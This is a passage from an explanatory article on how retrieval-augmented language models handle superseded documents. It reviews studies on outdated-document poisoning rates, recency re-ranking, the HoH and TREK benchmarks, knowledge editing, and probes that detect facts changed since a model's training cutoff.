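The remaining carbon budget is especially sensitive to new data because it is the difference between two large quantities. If the estimate of warming so far rises by 0.01 °C, less than 1%, the budget falls by about 22 billion tonnes (0.01 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000), or a sixth of what is left. A year of emissions uses almost a third of what is left. Anyone who asks for a remaining budget, a deadline or a country's treaty status needs a source dated within the past year, however authoritative the older report is.

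Adding the annual update to the collection would supply the newer budget, but AR6 would still contain the 500 billion figure. A search by meaning could return either figure or both, so the developer would also have to label the older figure as replaced or rely on the model to compare the dates.

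## When retrieval returns a superseded document

AR6's carbon budget is an example of a superseded document, a genuine document that was valid when written but has since been replaced. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) found that models that already know the newer answer often abandon it and repeat the superseded document instead.

One example is the Chevron doctrine in US administrative law. For four decades, it required courts to accept a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Supreme Court overruled it in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Suppose a bank asks a chatbot whether a new financial regulation would survive a legal challenge, and the system retrieves a 2020 memo stating that courts defer to the regulator. The memo is authentic and was correct when it was written, but a model that relies on it will overestimate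 the regulation's chances. The memo is still partly useful, because the Supreme Court left standing the earlier rulings that had relied on the doctrine.

### How the poisoning rate works

Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 reversals, which are questions whose correct answer has changed: 87 from medicine, 100 from law, 60 from software and 70 from platform policy (the rules of online services). For each question, they prepared two pieces of evidence in the same format, one supporting the current answer and one supporting the old answer, both based on dated official sources. Each piece is very short, with only a heading that includes the year and the recommended approach.

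The researchers first asked each question without any document. They then added the outdated one and calculated

poisoning rate = correct answers that the outdated document made wrong / correct answers without a document

The poisoning rate excludes questions that the model got wrong unaided, so it measures only the harm from the outdated document. GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly from memory but got 74 of them wrong when given the outdated document, a poisoning rate of 89%.

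The table shows the rates by subject. The prompt for the four open models included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's own knowledge. GPT-5.5 probably received the same instruction, which was the study's standard wording.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% (74 of 83) | 26% (12 of 46) | 11% (2 of 18) | 13% (2 of 15) |
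| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% (58 of 64) | 35% (26 of 75) | 17% (7 of 42) | 41% (21 of 51) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% (47 of 55) | 61% (33 of 54) | 25% (12 of 48) | 41% (16 of 39) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% (37 of 56) | 20% (12 of 60) | 29% (11 of 38) | 42% (20 of 48) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% (39 of 51) | 62% (34 of 55) | 35% (17 of 48) | 54% (20 of 37) |

GPT-4o graded the answers. It agreed with human graders on 92.5% of a sample of 200, but on only 84% of the platform policy answers, so the last column is the least certain. Answers it found unclear also counted as poisoned, although most of the failures the paper breaks down did state the old recommendation.

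### Neutral retrieval and instructions to follow the document

These rates partly measure instruction-following, because the prompt told the models to follow the document. The researchers therefore also tested a neutral prompt, which presented the document as "retrieved documentation" from a given year and gave no instruction. With this prompt, the outdated document still overturned 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers in medicine and 37% of Qwen2.5 7B's. Adding the instruction raised the rates to 66% and 75%. For each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

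Labelling the document "most current" had a less consistent effect. Without the instruction to follow the document, the label raised Qwen's rate from 37% to 61% but Llama's only from 30% to 34%. The label made no detectable difference when the prompt included that instruction.

Developers write such instructions to discourage a model from inventing facts, as ChatClimate's developers did for its standalone version. The instruction also works well when the document is current. In a test of six models on the medical questions, providing the current document corrected 97% to 100% of the answers the models had got wrong without it, and made no correct answer wrong. However, the models also follow outdated documents.

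Whether retrieval helps overall depends on how often it returns the wrong version. Let s be the share of searches that return only an outdated document, a the model's accuracy from memory, c its accuracy with a current document, and P its poisoning rate. If an outdated document never corrects a wrong answer, then

accuracy with retrieval = (1 − s) · c + s · a · (1 − P)

This is higher than a, the accuracy from memory, only if

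s < (c − a) / (c − a · (1 − P))

Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% of the medical questions correctly from memory and 99% with the current document. With the instruction, its poisoning rate was 66%. At these rates, retrieval would improve its accuracy as long as fewer than 45% of searches returned an outdated document. The limit is lower for a model that already knows more. If a model is right 95% of the time from memory and 99% with current documents, and its poisoning rate is 89%, the limit is only about 5%. Those figures are close to GPT-5.5's in medicine.

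The calculation applies only to changes that happened before the model's knowledge cutoff. For later changes, the model's accuracy from memory is close to zero, so retrieval can hardly make it worse.

### The same document on two different dates

In the poisoning test, the current and outdated documents make different recommendations. To find out whether models consider when a document applies, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document fixed and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. They used 50 reversals for which official sources showed clearly when the old recommendation had ended. Each model saw the same document, question and two possible answers twice, once with a date on which the document was still valid and once with a later date. The researchers then calculated

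gap = share of old answers while the document was valid − share of old answers after its replacement

A model that always switched correctly would score 100 points, and one that ignored the date would score zero, whether it always trusted or always rejected the document. Two further versions of the prompt also stated the date on which the document stopped applying, one in a sentence and the other in a small table.

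| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

With dates alone, Qwen2.5 72B switched correctly for 6 of the 50 reversals. With an explicit end date, it switched for all 50.

The task is easier with an explicit end date, because the model only has to compare two dates. Without one, a model given a document from 2015 and a question from 2025 cannot tell from the dates whether anything changed in between, so it has to remember the replacement. If it never learned about the replacement, following the document is reasonable. The experiment shows that large models can apply an end date, but when they follow a superseded document that lacks one, the results do not distinguish poor reasoning about dates from missing knowledge. In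 practice, authors rarely know when their document will lapse, so the end date usually has to come from whatever replaced it.

Tests inside the two larger models support this reading. When the researchers replaced a model's internal representation of the later date with that of the earlier one, its preference moved back towards the old answer. This is unsurprising, since making the swap at the first layer is almost the same as retyping the date. The researchers also traced the effect to particular attention heads, the components of a layer's attention step, which is more informative. The same heads helped the models compare ordinary dates and check whether a number exceeded a threshold. The models therefore seem to use a general mechanism for comparison, which cannot help if the prompt contains no end date to compare. The tests covered at most 20 questions per model, all chosen because the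 model already switched answers as expected.

A model may follow an outdated document even if it labels that document as superseded when asked. Llama 3.1 8B labeled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. When separate prompts told it to follow the same outdated documents, it gave wrong answers to 35 of the 53 questions it had answered correctly from memory.

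### Ranking newer documents higher

A developer can instead try to keep outdated documents away from the model. Retrieval systems often search in two stages, first collecting candidates and then re-ranking them. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker that took the four documents most similar to the question and scored each one:

score = 0.5 · similarity + 0.5 · recency + 0.1 · replacement notice

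Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. The last term is 1 if the document mentions a replacement and 0 otherwise. If an index spans 25 years, a document five years newer gains 0.5 × 5/25 = 0.1 points, enough to offset a similarity score 0.2 lower. If the index spans 50 years, the same five years offset only half as much.

The index held one current and two outdated documents for each question. The table shows the share of poisoned answers when the system ranked by similarity alone and when it used the re-ranker.

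| Subject and model | Correct dates: similarity → re-ranked | No dates: similarity → re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% → 54.0% | 67.0% → 66.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% → 61.0% | 75.0% → 71.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5 7B | 60.9% → 56.3% | 59.8% → 57.5% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% → 52.9% | 49.4% → 50.6% |

With correct dates, re-ranking reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. Without dates, none of the changes was statistically significant. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document, which was worse than ignoring dates.

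More than half of the answers were poisoned even with correct dates. This may be partly because the answers were counted differently. The percentages match whole numbers of answers out of all 100 legal and all 87 medical questions, so they probably include questions that the models would have got wrong from memory. But Qwen2.5 7B had answered 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly when it received the current document, so most of its remaining errors probably arose because the re-ranker still chose an outdated document.

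A re-ranker also cannot promote a document that the first search missed. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) reports tests on two real collections in which similarity search alone never placed the newest relevant item in the top ten. In one test, re-ranking the 50 most similar candidates could have moved that item into the top ten at most 20% of the time, because it was usually not among them.

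False dates can also mislead language models that rank passages. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025), researchers added invented publication dates to passages without changing anything else. The models ranked passages higher when they had newer dates, according to a summary in *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026). A web page that displays today's date above an old text could rank higher for the same reason.

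### HoH: outdated passages among current ones

A search often returns old and new versions together. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a test of this from Wikipedia facts. They compared monthly copies of the encyclopedia from June to November 2024, used software to find sentences that had changed, and had language models discard those that were only reworded. A language model then turned each factual change into a question with a current and an outdated answer. The test has 96,124 questions and a search engine with 219,463 current and old articles.

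The main tests used 10,000 of the questions. The prompt included the current date, each document's last-modified date, and an instruction to prefer the newest information. The table compares two cases with three passages each. In the first, the model received one current passage and two irrelevant ones. In the second, an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones.

| Model | Correct without the outdated passage | Correct with it | Wrong without it | Wrong with it |
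|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 81.1% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 4.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.2% | 54.5% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

In the remaining cases, the model expressed uncertainty. One outdated passage therefore lowered accuracy by 12 to 23 percentage points, even though the correct answer was also in the prompt. Irrelevant passages had a much smaller effect. Increasing their number from two to six lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by less than half a point.

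The order of the passages also affected accuracy, but the better order depended on the model. When the prompt contained only the current and the outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the questions correctly with the newest first and 75% with the oldest first. Qwen2.5 7B answered 42% correctly with the newest first and 70% with the oldest first. A developer who sorts documents by date would therefore have to test the order again after changing models.

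Ouyang and colleagues also tried lowering the scores of older documents in the search engine. This reduced the share of searches with an outdated document in the top five from 88% to 50%, but the share with a relevant current document also fell, from 87% to 70%. A penalty for age also pushes down old pages that are still correct.

A rough estimate suggests that the filter loses more correct answers than it gains. If an outdated document lowers accuracy by 12 to 23 percentage points, removing one from 39 searches in 100 would gain about five to nine correct answers. Removing the current document from 17 searches could lose up to 17 correct answers, though fewer if the model remembers some of them. The filter looks better if a wrong answer does more harm than an admission of ignorance, as it often does in policy or investment advice.

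One alternative is to organise the facts before the model answers. In *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, Özer and Yıldız (2025) had a language model extract facts from old Wikipedia pages and store each one with its date. On questions that three models had answered correctly from memory, accuracy fell to 76–78% when the models were given the latest full page, but only to 90–92% when they were given the stored facts.

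### Keeping a record of replacements

The main weakness of ranking by age is that it demotes old documents that are still in force. Explicit end dates avoid this, because an old document without one can stay at the top. They also help with questions about the past, for which the newest version is the wrong one. For example, the standard French corporate tax rate was 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. An accountant correcting a 2019 return needs the 31% rate.

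Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, stored 32,436 versions of French tax provisions with their start and end dates. Their system used the date in a question to select the version. Models answered 98.3% of 209 questions correctly with this system, and 2.7% with only the current law. The comparison is one-sided by design, because the researchers chose questions that no tested model could answer from memory, and the current text contained the answer to only one of them. The 98.3% is the more useful result, although 84% of the questions already named the article of law. Prior and colleagues found a similar benefit from filtering German statutes by date, while web search tended to favour newer law even when an older version applied.

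Such a system depends on an accurate record of which documents have been replaced. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) had models check answers that cited a replaced internet standard. The models received the titles, dates and summaries of both the old and the new standard and, in some versions, a record of which standard had replaced which. With a correct record, they caught at least 47 of 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed those 24 old standards as still in force. The table shows how many of these 24 outdated citations each model caught.

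| Model | Both standards, no record | With the incomplete record | Incomplete record plus a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The incomplete record was worse than no record, because the models relied on it instead of the other evidence they were given. When warned that the record might omit replacements, all the models except Gemma again caught most of the replacements that the record had caused them to miss. The warning also brought back false alarms about older standards that were still valid. The test covers one kind of technical document, but it is encouraging that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified nearly all the replacements when they could compare the two versions.

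### From medicine and law to markets and geopolitics

These results should carry over best to economic policy with formal rules. A tariff, a sanctions list or a tax rate changes on a known date, and an official text identifies what it replaces, much as in law. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 644 Bangladeshi customs documents issued between 1969 and 2025. When a prompt included a confident statement based on the wrong version of a rule, no model gave a fully correct answer more than 28% of the time, even when the prompt also contained the correct text. The grading was strict, since an answer with a wrong date usually scored zero, but a partly correct answer can still lead an importer to pay the wrong duty.

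The size of the effect is harder to generalize. GPT-5.5's poisoning rate was 89% in medicine but 26% in law, and the two small open models differed by more than 40 points on the same legal questions. A figure from one subject is not a safe estimate for another, or for the models that have since replaced GPT-5.5. For example, the 89% rate in medicine is not a safe estimate of how often an old report will mislead a chatbot that is advising an investor.

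Market data become outdated without any authority withdrawing them. A share price from March remains correct for March, but using it for December is an error. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that *HoH*'s monthly copies of Wikipedia cannot follow such rapid changes. *Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG* (2026) lists figures from the wrong fiscal period among the errors of a system that answers questions from company filings. In *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) built a test closer to this situation. They wrote fictional company documents in which an old figure appears in the present tense and is not labelled as outdated. A model cannot know the right figure from memory, so it has to choose between the documents.

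A model asked about last week's bond yields usually has no correct answer in memory for an old document to overturn, so the question would be excluded from the poisoning rate. An outdated page can still do harm, because the user receives an old figure with a genuine citation. A low poisoning rate would therefore offer little reassurance about questions on fast-moving markets.

Geopolitical analysis differs even more from medicine and law. For *GeopoliticalQA*, Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues (2026) collected 415 reports that mix facts with forecasts, competing accounts and recommendations. They found that models struggled with questions about inferences and risks even when given the right passages, though the study did not test outdated reports. Like AR6, a geopolitical report can age unevenly. Its description of a country's oil fields may stay accurate for years after a coup has made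 its forecast of who will govern obsolete. A search of the open web may return several kinds of misleading page at once, and the TREK benchmark tests this situation.

Events can make an analysis obsolete before anyone writes a replacement. An assessment of Venezuela published on 2 January 2026 could have been accurate, correctly dated and the newest document in a bank's collection. By the next morning Maduro was in US custody, but a re-ranker would still have put the assessment first. No record would have listed it as replaced, and its date would have made it look more reliable than the bank's other documents.

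## Live search over conflicting pages: the TREK benchmark

A single web search can return an outdated page, a current page about a slightly different subject and a page that is false. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied how models handle such results in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*. For their project, TREK (Temporal Reasoning over Evolving Knowledge), they took 144 questions with fast-changing answers from three existing tests, gave models a search tool, and traced wrong answers to the step that failed.

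One TREK example concerns the record for the most Album of the Year wins at the Grammys. The sound engineer Șerban Ghenea holds it with five, according to Guinness World Records' *Most Grammys won by a recording engineer/mixer*. Pages written before he won his fifth in February 2024 list him as tied at four with another engineer, Tom Coyne. Many newer pages name Taylor Swift, whose four wins are the record only among performers, according to Guinness World Records' *Most Album of the Year awards won at the Grammys*. A model that answers "Taylor Swift" may therefore have found a recent, accurate page about the performers' record.

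### Where a search can fail

The failures in TREK occur when a model does search, whereas ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture may have involved no search. The last column below gives a hypothetical example of each failure for the Grammy question.

| Stage | What goes wrong | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The model searches for the wrong thing | It looks for the record as of 2023 |
| Retrieval | The query is sensible, but no result contains the answer | Every result predates February 2024 |
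| Distraction | The results contain the answer, but another page misleads the model | It finds Ghenea's five wins and still answers "Swift" |
| Interpretation | The model fails even with only the correct pages | It miscounts the wins in a table |

To find the stage, the researchers' software starts from a wrong answer, the reference answer and the pages that support it. It then runs up to three checks:

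1. It looks for the supporting pages, or others with the same facts, among the search results. If they are missing, a language model judges whether the queries were reasonable, which separates a retrieval failure from a query failure.
2. It asks the original model again, using only the correct pages. Another wrong answer counts as an interpretation failure.
3. If the model gets it right this time, the software asks once more with the correct pages and everything the original search returned. A wrong answer now counts as distraction.

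The second and third checks differ only in the extra pages, so those pages are the likely cause of the new mistake. But a model's answers also vary by chance, and a single rerun cannot rule out chance as the cause. The software reruns the model even when the original search missed the answer, so one question can have both a search failure and a reasoning failure. Two people reviewed 94 errors, and their labels agreed closely with the software's (Cohen's kappa 0.93).

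Before tracing anything, Hu and colleagues set aside cases in which the reference answer or the grading was wrong. Temporal drift caused most of the faulty reference answers. In 76% of them the true answer had changed, and in another 10% the source page no longer supported the reference answer.

### Accuracy with and without search

The leading models in the study date from early 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. The table shows their accuracy at high reasoning effort. The last three models listed have public weights.

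| Model | Without search | With search | Hardest subset, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 35.4% | 58.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 51.4% | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13.9% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8% | 16.0% | 9.4% |

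Search helped every model and helped the strong ones most. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4 on the hardest subset is a single question out of 64.

That subset comes from *SealQA*, by Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025). They wrote questions that would produce conflicting or unhelpful search results, then refined each one until several models failed repeatedly. A score of 55% on such questions is therefore weak evidence of how often a model fails on ordinary ones. Search results can also make a model less accurate. When Pham and colleagues added Google results to the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 22.4% to 11.0% on their larger set of 254 questions.

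The gap between GPT-5.4 and the open models depends heavily on the search tool. GPT-5.4 used OpenAI's built-in search, while the open models used Tavily, an independent service. When Hu and colleagues connected GPT-5.4 to Tavily, it scored 41.0%, below its score without search and close to Qwen3.8-27B's 40.3%. Giving Qwen access to OpenAI's search through another model raised its score only to 42.4%. GPT-5.4's advantage seems to come from using the model with OpenAI's own search tool. A bank that connects GPT-5.4 to a different search service cannot count on the same accuracy.

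### Failing after finding the answer

Hu and colleagues traced the errors of the two best systems in detail. They report percentages, but readers can calculate the number of cases from these and the significance tests.

| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Errors traced | 18 | 26 |
| Query or retrieval failure | 27.8% (5) | 23.1% (6) |
| Distraction or interpretation failure | 88.9% (16) | 100% (26) |
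| Only a distraction or interpretation failure | 72% (13) | 77% (20) |

The second and third rows overlap because some questions failed in both ways. The last row is the best measure of the main finding, that in roughly three out of four traced errors the search had returned everything the model needed. Distraction was the more common cause, although interpretation failures became more frequent on harder questions.

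These numbers are small, and the 18 traced errors are only part of the 43 that GPT-5.4 made on the 144 questions. Some of the other 25 answers were probably correct but marked wrong because the reference answer was outdated. If that were true of all 25, GPT-5.4's accuracy would be 87.5% instead of 70.1%. The real figure is probably somewhere in between.

### Why choosing the newest page is not enough

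If outdated pages were the only problem, a model could simply trust the most recent one. Many earlier tests reward this shortcut, including HoH, in which nearly all the misleading passages are older than the correct one. Hu and colleagues therefore built a second benchmark with fixed sets of pages for the same 144 questions. Besides the correct pages, each set has up to about 20 misleading ones of four kinds:

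- **Outdated pages**, such as one from before February 2024 with Ghenea and Coyne tied on four wins.
- **Pages on a slightly different question**, such as a 2026 article about Swift's record among performers. The researchers preferred pages newer than the correct one.
- **Republished claims**, such as the old four-win tie with a 2026 date.
- **Fabrications**, made by changing a few words in a correct page so that, for example, the engineer John Hanes has six wins.

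Choosing the newest page works only against the first kind. Reasoning about the content doesn't always help either. For example, a count of wins can only rise, so a count of five must be more recent than a count of four, but the same reasoning would lead a model to accept an invented count of six.

The table shows the model's accuracy when it answered directly from all the pages and when it filtered them first. The filtering step was a separate request to discard irrelevant, superseded or untrustworthy pages.

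| Misleading pages | GPT-5.4 mini, direct | GPT-5.4 mini, filtered | Qwen3.8-27B, direct | Qwen3.8-27B, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | – | 70.1% | – |
| Outdated | 64.6% | 62.5% | 63.9% | 64.6% |
| Outdated and different question | 55.6% | 52.8% | 61.8% | 58.3% |
| All four kinds, web addresses shown | 43.1% | 57.6% | 43.1% | 59.0% |
| All four kinds, web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 43.1% | 34.7% | 43.1% |

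Both models missed about 30% of the questions even without misleading pages. Outdated reference answers may account for some of these misses, because the researchers kept the original answers.

The evidence on pages about a different question is mixed. Replacing half of the outdated pages with them lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score by another 9.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 16.7), but lowered Qwen's by only 2.1. Republished and fabricated pages lowered scores far more. However, they made up about half of the misleading pages in those tests, which is probably much more than an ordinary search would return, so the results are better read as a stress test than as an estimate of everyday accuracy.

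The models also depended on each page's date and web address. Swapping the dates of correct and outdated pages, without changing their text, lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. Swapping the web addresses of real and synthetic pages lowered it by 23.6 points. The synthetic pages had addresses such as totally-real-news.info, which made them easy to reject. A real publisher of false news would choose a more believable name, so the tests with hidden addresses may be closer to real use.

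Filtering recovered 14 to 16 points when the addresses were visible and 8 to 9 when they were hidden. It gave no clear benefit when all the misleading pages were genuine. Two other remedies did no better overall. One had the model list each page's answer, date and source before comparing them. The other re-ranked the pages by multiplying their relevance by

weight = 2^(−(age in days / 365)²)

and kept the top ten. A two-year-old page gets a weight of 1/16, so in 2026 a report of Ghenea's fifth win would rank far below an equally relevant new article about Swift. Re-ranking lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score in all four tests.

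### Pages that a model finds but does not open

TREK counts a page as retrieved if it appears in the search results, even if the model never opens it. Some of the failures after retrieval could therefore occur because the model saw only the snippet, the short extract shown under each result. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) stud

ied this directly, using 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, including company revenues, share tickers, drug labels and footballers' clubs.

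They first tested GPT-5.6 Luna with its own web search. Luna is newer than GPT-5.4 but is the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 models. It correctly answered 93.5% of the plain questions it did not decline. When it had to judge whether a statement was accurate, search raised its score from 55.7% to 97.5%. These questions mostly ask for a single fact, so the scores do not show that Luna would beat GPT-5.4 on TREK.

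Luna opened no page in 53.6% of its searches. In one case from August 2026, the researchers asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Luna ran one search of PayPal's website, received 18 results, opened none and answered that Chriss was still chief executive, citing an old article on the site.

To compare models fairly, Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six open-model configurations the same ten search results for each fact. Answers based only on snippets were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened and cited a page. Differences between the models may explain part of this gap, since Qwen3-8B was the least accurate on plain questions and also opened the fewest pages.

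In a further experiment, the researchers asked each of three open models about 50 athletes who had changed clubs, once with the list of search results and once with the athlete's Wikipedia page already in the prompt. The table shows how often each model endorsed the old club.

| Model | With search results | With the page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
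| Qwen3-8B | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma never opened a page on its own, so reading the right one could well have prevented its errors. But putting that page in the prompt also removed the other search results, so the improvement could have come from reading the page, the lack of distracting results, or both.

Qwen3-8B's remaining errors show that a current page can influence a model without changing its answer. The researchers examined the model's layers using prompts that stated the old club but included the current page. When the model failed, it favored the new club in the earlier of the upper layers, then switched to the old one just before answering. Because the prompts stated the old club, the page conflicted with the rest of the prompt as well as with the model's memory.

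When the researchers asked for sources, 27 of the 33 relevant citations for outdated answers contradicted those answers, compared with 6 of 694 for current answers. A reader who opened the link would therefore catch many of these errors, but not the one about PayPal, because the cited article was also out of date.

### Updating the weights instead

A developer could avoid the search by putting new facts into the model. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning*, compared this with retrieval. They extracted 513 dated facts from Wikipedia, covering January 2024 to October 2025 and including changes of chief executive and economic policy. They tested models whose knowledge ended before 2024. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, the only model on which they tried every method.

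| Method | Facts from before 2024 | One new fact | Several dates | Several subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46.0% | 11.3% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| ROME (editing) | 10.8% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT (editing) | 25.2% | 8.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| WISE (editing) | 46.9% | 11.1% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| LoRA (further training) | 35.1% | 71.2% | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| Basic retrieval | 10.8% | 80.3% | 39.9% | 17.0% |
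| Retrieval with follow-up searches | 6.3% | 64.5% | 47.3% | 32.2% |
| Chronos (retrieval with a timeline) | 50.5% | 92.4% | 63.8% | 61.0% |

Knowledge editing changes a small part of the weights to replace a particular fact. ROME and MEMIT locate the weights associated with that fact and change them, while WISE keeps its edits in a separate memory. In these tests, the model learned little from any of the three methods, and ROME and MEMIT also damaged its existing knowledge. Hundreds of successive edits can interfere with one another, and an edit overwrites the old answer without keeping its date. For example, the title of the world's richest person passed between Elon Musk, Bernard Arnault and Jeff Bezos in 2024. After WISE's edits, the model answered "Elon Musk" for all five dates tested, which was wrong for three of them.

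LoRA trains small additional matrices alongside the original weights. With it, the model learned most of the individual facts but could rarely combine them. Its accuracy on older facts also fell by 11 points, another case of catastrophic forgetting.

The test's design mostly explains why retrieval appears to do even more damage to old knowledge. The database contained only facts from 2024 onwards, and the prompt restricted the model to those facts. Chronos, the researchers' own method, lets the model add facts it learned in training. When they removed that step, GPT-4o's accuracy on older facts fell from 64.0% to 6.3%.

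Chronos also handles dates differently from a system that prefers new pages. It ranks each fact by

score = 0.75 · similarity + 0.25 · exp(−d/180)

where d is the number of days between the fact and the period in the question. A question about March 2024 therefore favours facts from around March 2024, even if newer ones exist. Chronos then arranges the facts on a timeline, which helped most with questions about several subjects. With GPT-4o it answered 96.3% of the questions about one new fact. But the database held short, dated facts without the rumours and near-matches of a live search, so the score is closer to a ceiling than to what a chatbot would achieve on the web.

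### Disagreement about the main bottleneck

Hu and colleagues conclude that reasoning after retrieval is the main bottleneck, but *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* points to retrieval itself. For that study, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested six models with web search in February 2026, using multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reports in six languages. The best four models scored above 90%, according to *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article about the study. Retrieval failures caused 38.8% of the errors, and another 32.7% arose when a model found a page on the right topic that did not answer the question.

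The two studies may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The second kind of error resembles relying on a page about Swift's record, which TREK would count as distraction if the correct page was also among the results. The studies also use different kinds of questions. A news question often depends on one detail in one recent report, so the search must find that report or an equivalent. TREK's questions more often require a model to combine pages or tell similar records apart. *An Automated Pipeline for Provably Retrieval-Dependent Benchmark Construction over Dynamic Knowledge* found the same division within a single test. Missing evidence limited performance on simple questions, while faulty reasoning limited it on complex ones even when the model had the evidence.

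TREK's results also show that retrieval still matters. Hu and colleagues traced errors only for systems using OpenAI's search, the best tool they tried with GPT-5.4. Switching GPT-5.4 to Tavily lowered its score by 29 points, a larger drop than misleading pages caused for GPT-5.4 mini in all but the harshest tests. Reasoning may be the main limit for a leading model with a good search tool, but a poor tool can make retrieval the limit again.

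Where the model is likely to fail therefore depends on the request. If an analyst asks for this month's policy rate, the main risk is that the search misses the latest decision. If the analyst asks for a ranking of ten countries by their latest inflation rates, the search may find every figure, but the model could still mix annual rates with monthly ones or compare different months.

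## How to detect that a model's knowledge is out of date

A model can be as confident of an outdated answer as of a current one, so its confidence is a poor guide to which facts to check. Elbadry and colleagues tested eleven existing methods for spotting doubtful answers, using facts that might have changed since a model's cutoff. Some measure the probability the model assigns to its answer. One, semantic entropy, measures how much the answers to a repeated question differ in meaning. Others look inside the model for signs that an answer is wrong or uncertain.

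The researchers rated each method by its AUROC, which for this task is

AUROC = P(score of a changed fact > score of an unchanged fact)

The score is the chance that a method ranks a random pair correctly. A perfect method scores 1, and a coin toss scores 0.5. The formula based on past changes scored about 0.71 on the same test. The eleven methods scored between 0.49 and 0.56 when averaged over six models, so they were almost useless for this purpose.

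### A classifier that reads the model's internal state

Elbadry and colleagues did much better with a simple classifier trained to detect change itself. They took the vector h that one of the model's layers produces at the point where the answer begins, and calculated

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and the function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The classifier learns w and b from facts labelled as changed or unchanged, and p is its estimate of the probability that a new fact has changed since the cutoff. Training the classifier does not change the language model. The researchers trained the classifier on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest. They kept all questions about the same fact on the same side of the split, so the classifier could not succeed by memorising individual facts.

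The classifier could still have scored well just by using the year in the question, because questions about 2026 concern changed facts far more often than questions about 2012. Its AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.98 when all years were included, but fell to between 0.80 and 0.93 when it was trained and tested only on years after each model's cutoff. The lower range is the fairer measure, and it is still far above the results of the other methods.

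The classifier might also have learned only that some kinds of position, such as football coach, change hands often. To test this, the researchers extended the data from four kinds of fact to eighteen, trained on seventeen and tested on the one left out. The average AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.88 when the training data included every kind. Some of the classifier's performance therefore depends on having seen similar facts, but most of it carries over to new kinds of fact.

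A model's internal state can reflect a change that happened after its training data ended, plausibly because older text contains hints of what is coming, such as a contract about to expire or an approaching election. The study does not establish where the signal comes from, but its results are consistent with this explanation. The AUROC was 0.945 for the quarter of facts that a large public collection of training text mentions most often alongside dates, and 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest such mentions.

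### What a limited number of checks can catch

Nobody can look up every fact in a long answer. To simulate this limit, the researchers checked only the 20% of test questions that each method ranked highest. The last column of the table applies the results to an invented example in which 20 of 100 facts are outdated and the user can check 20.

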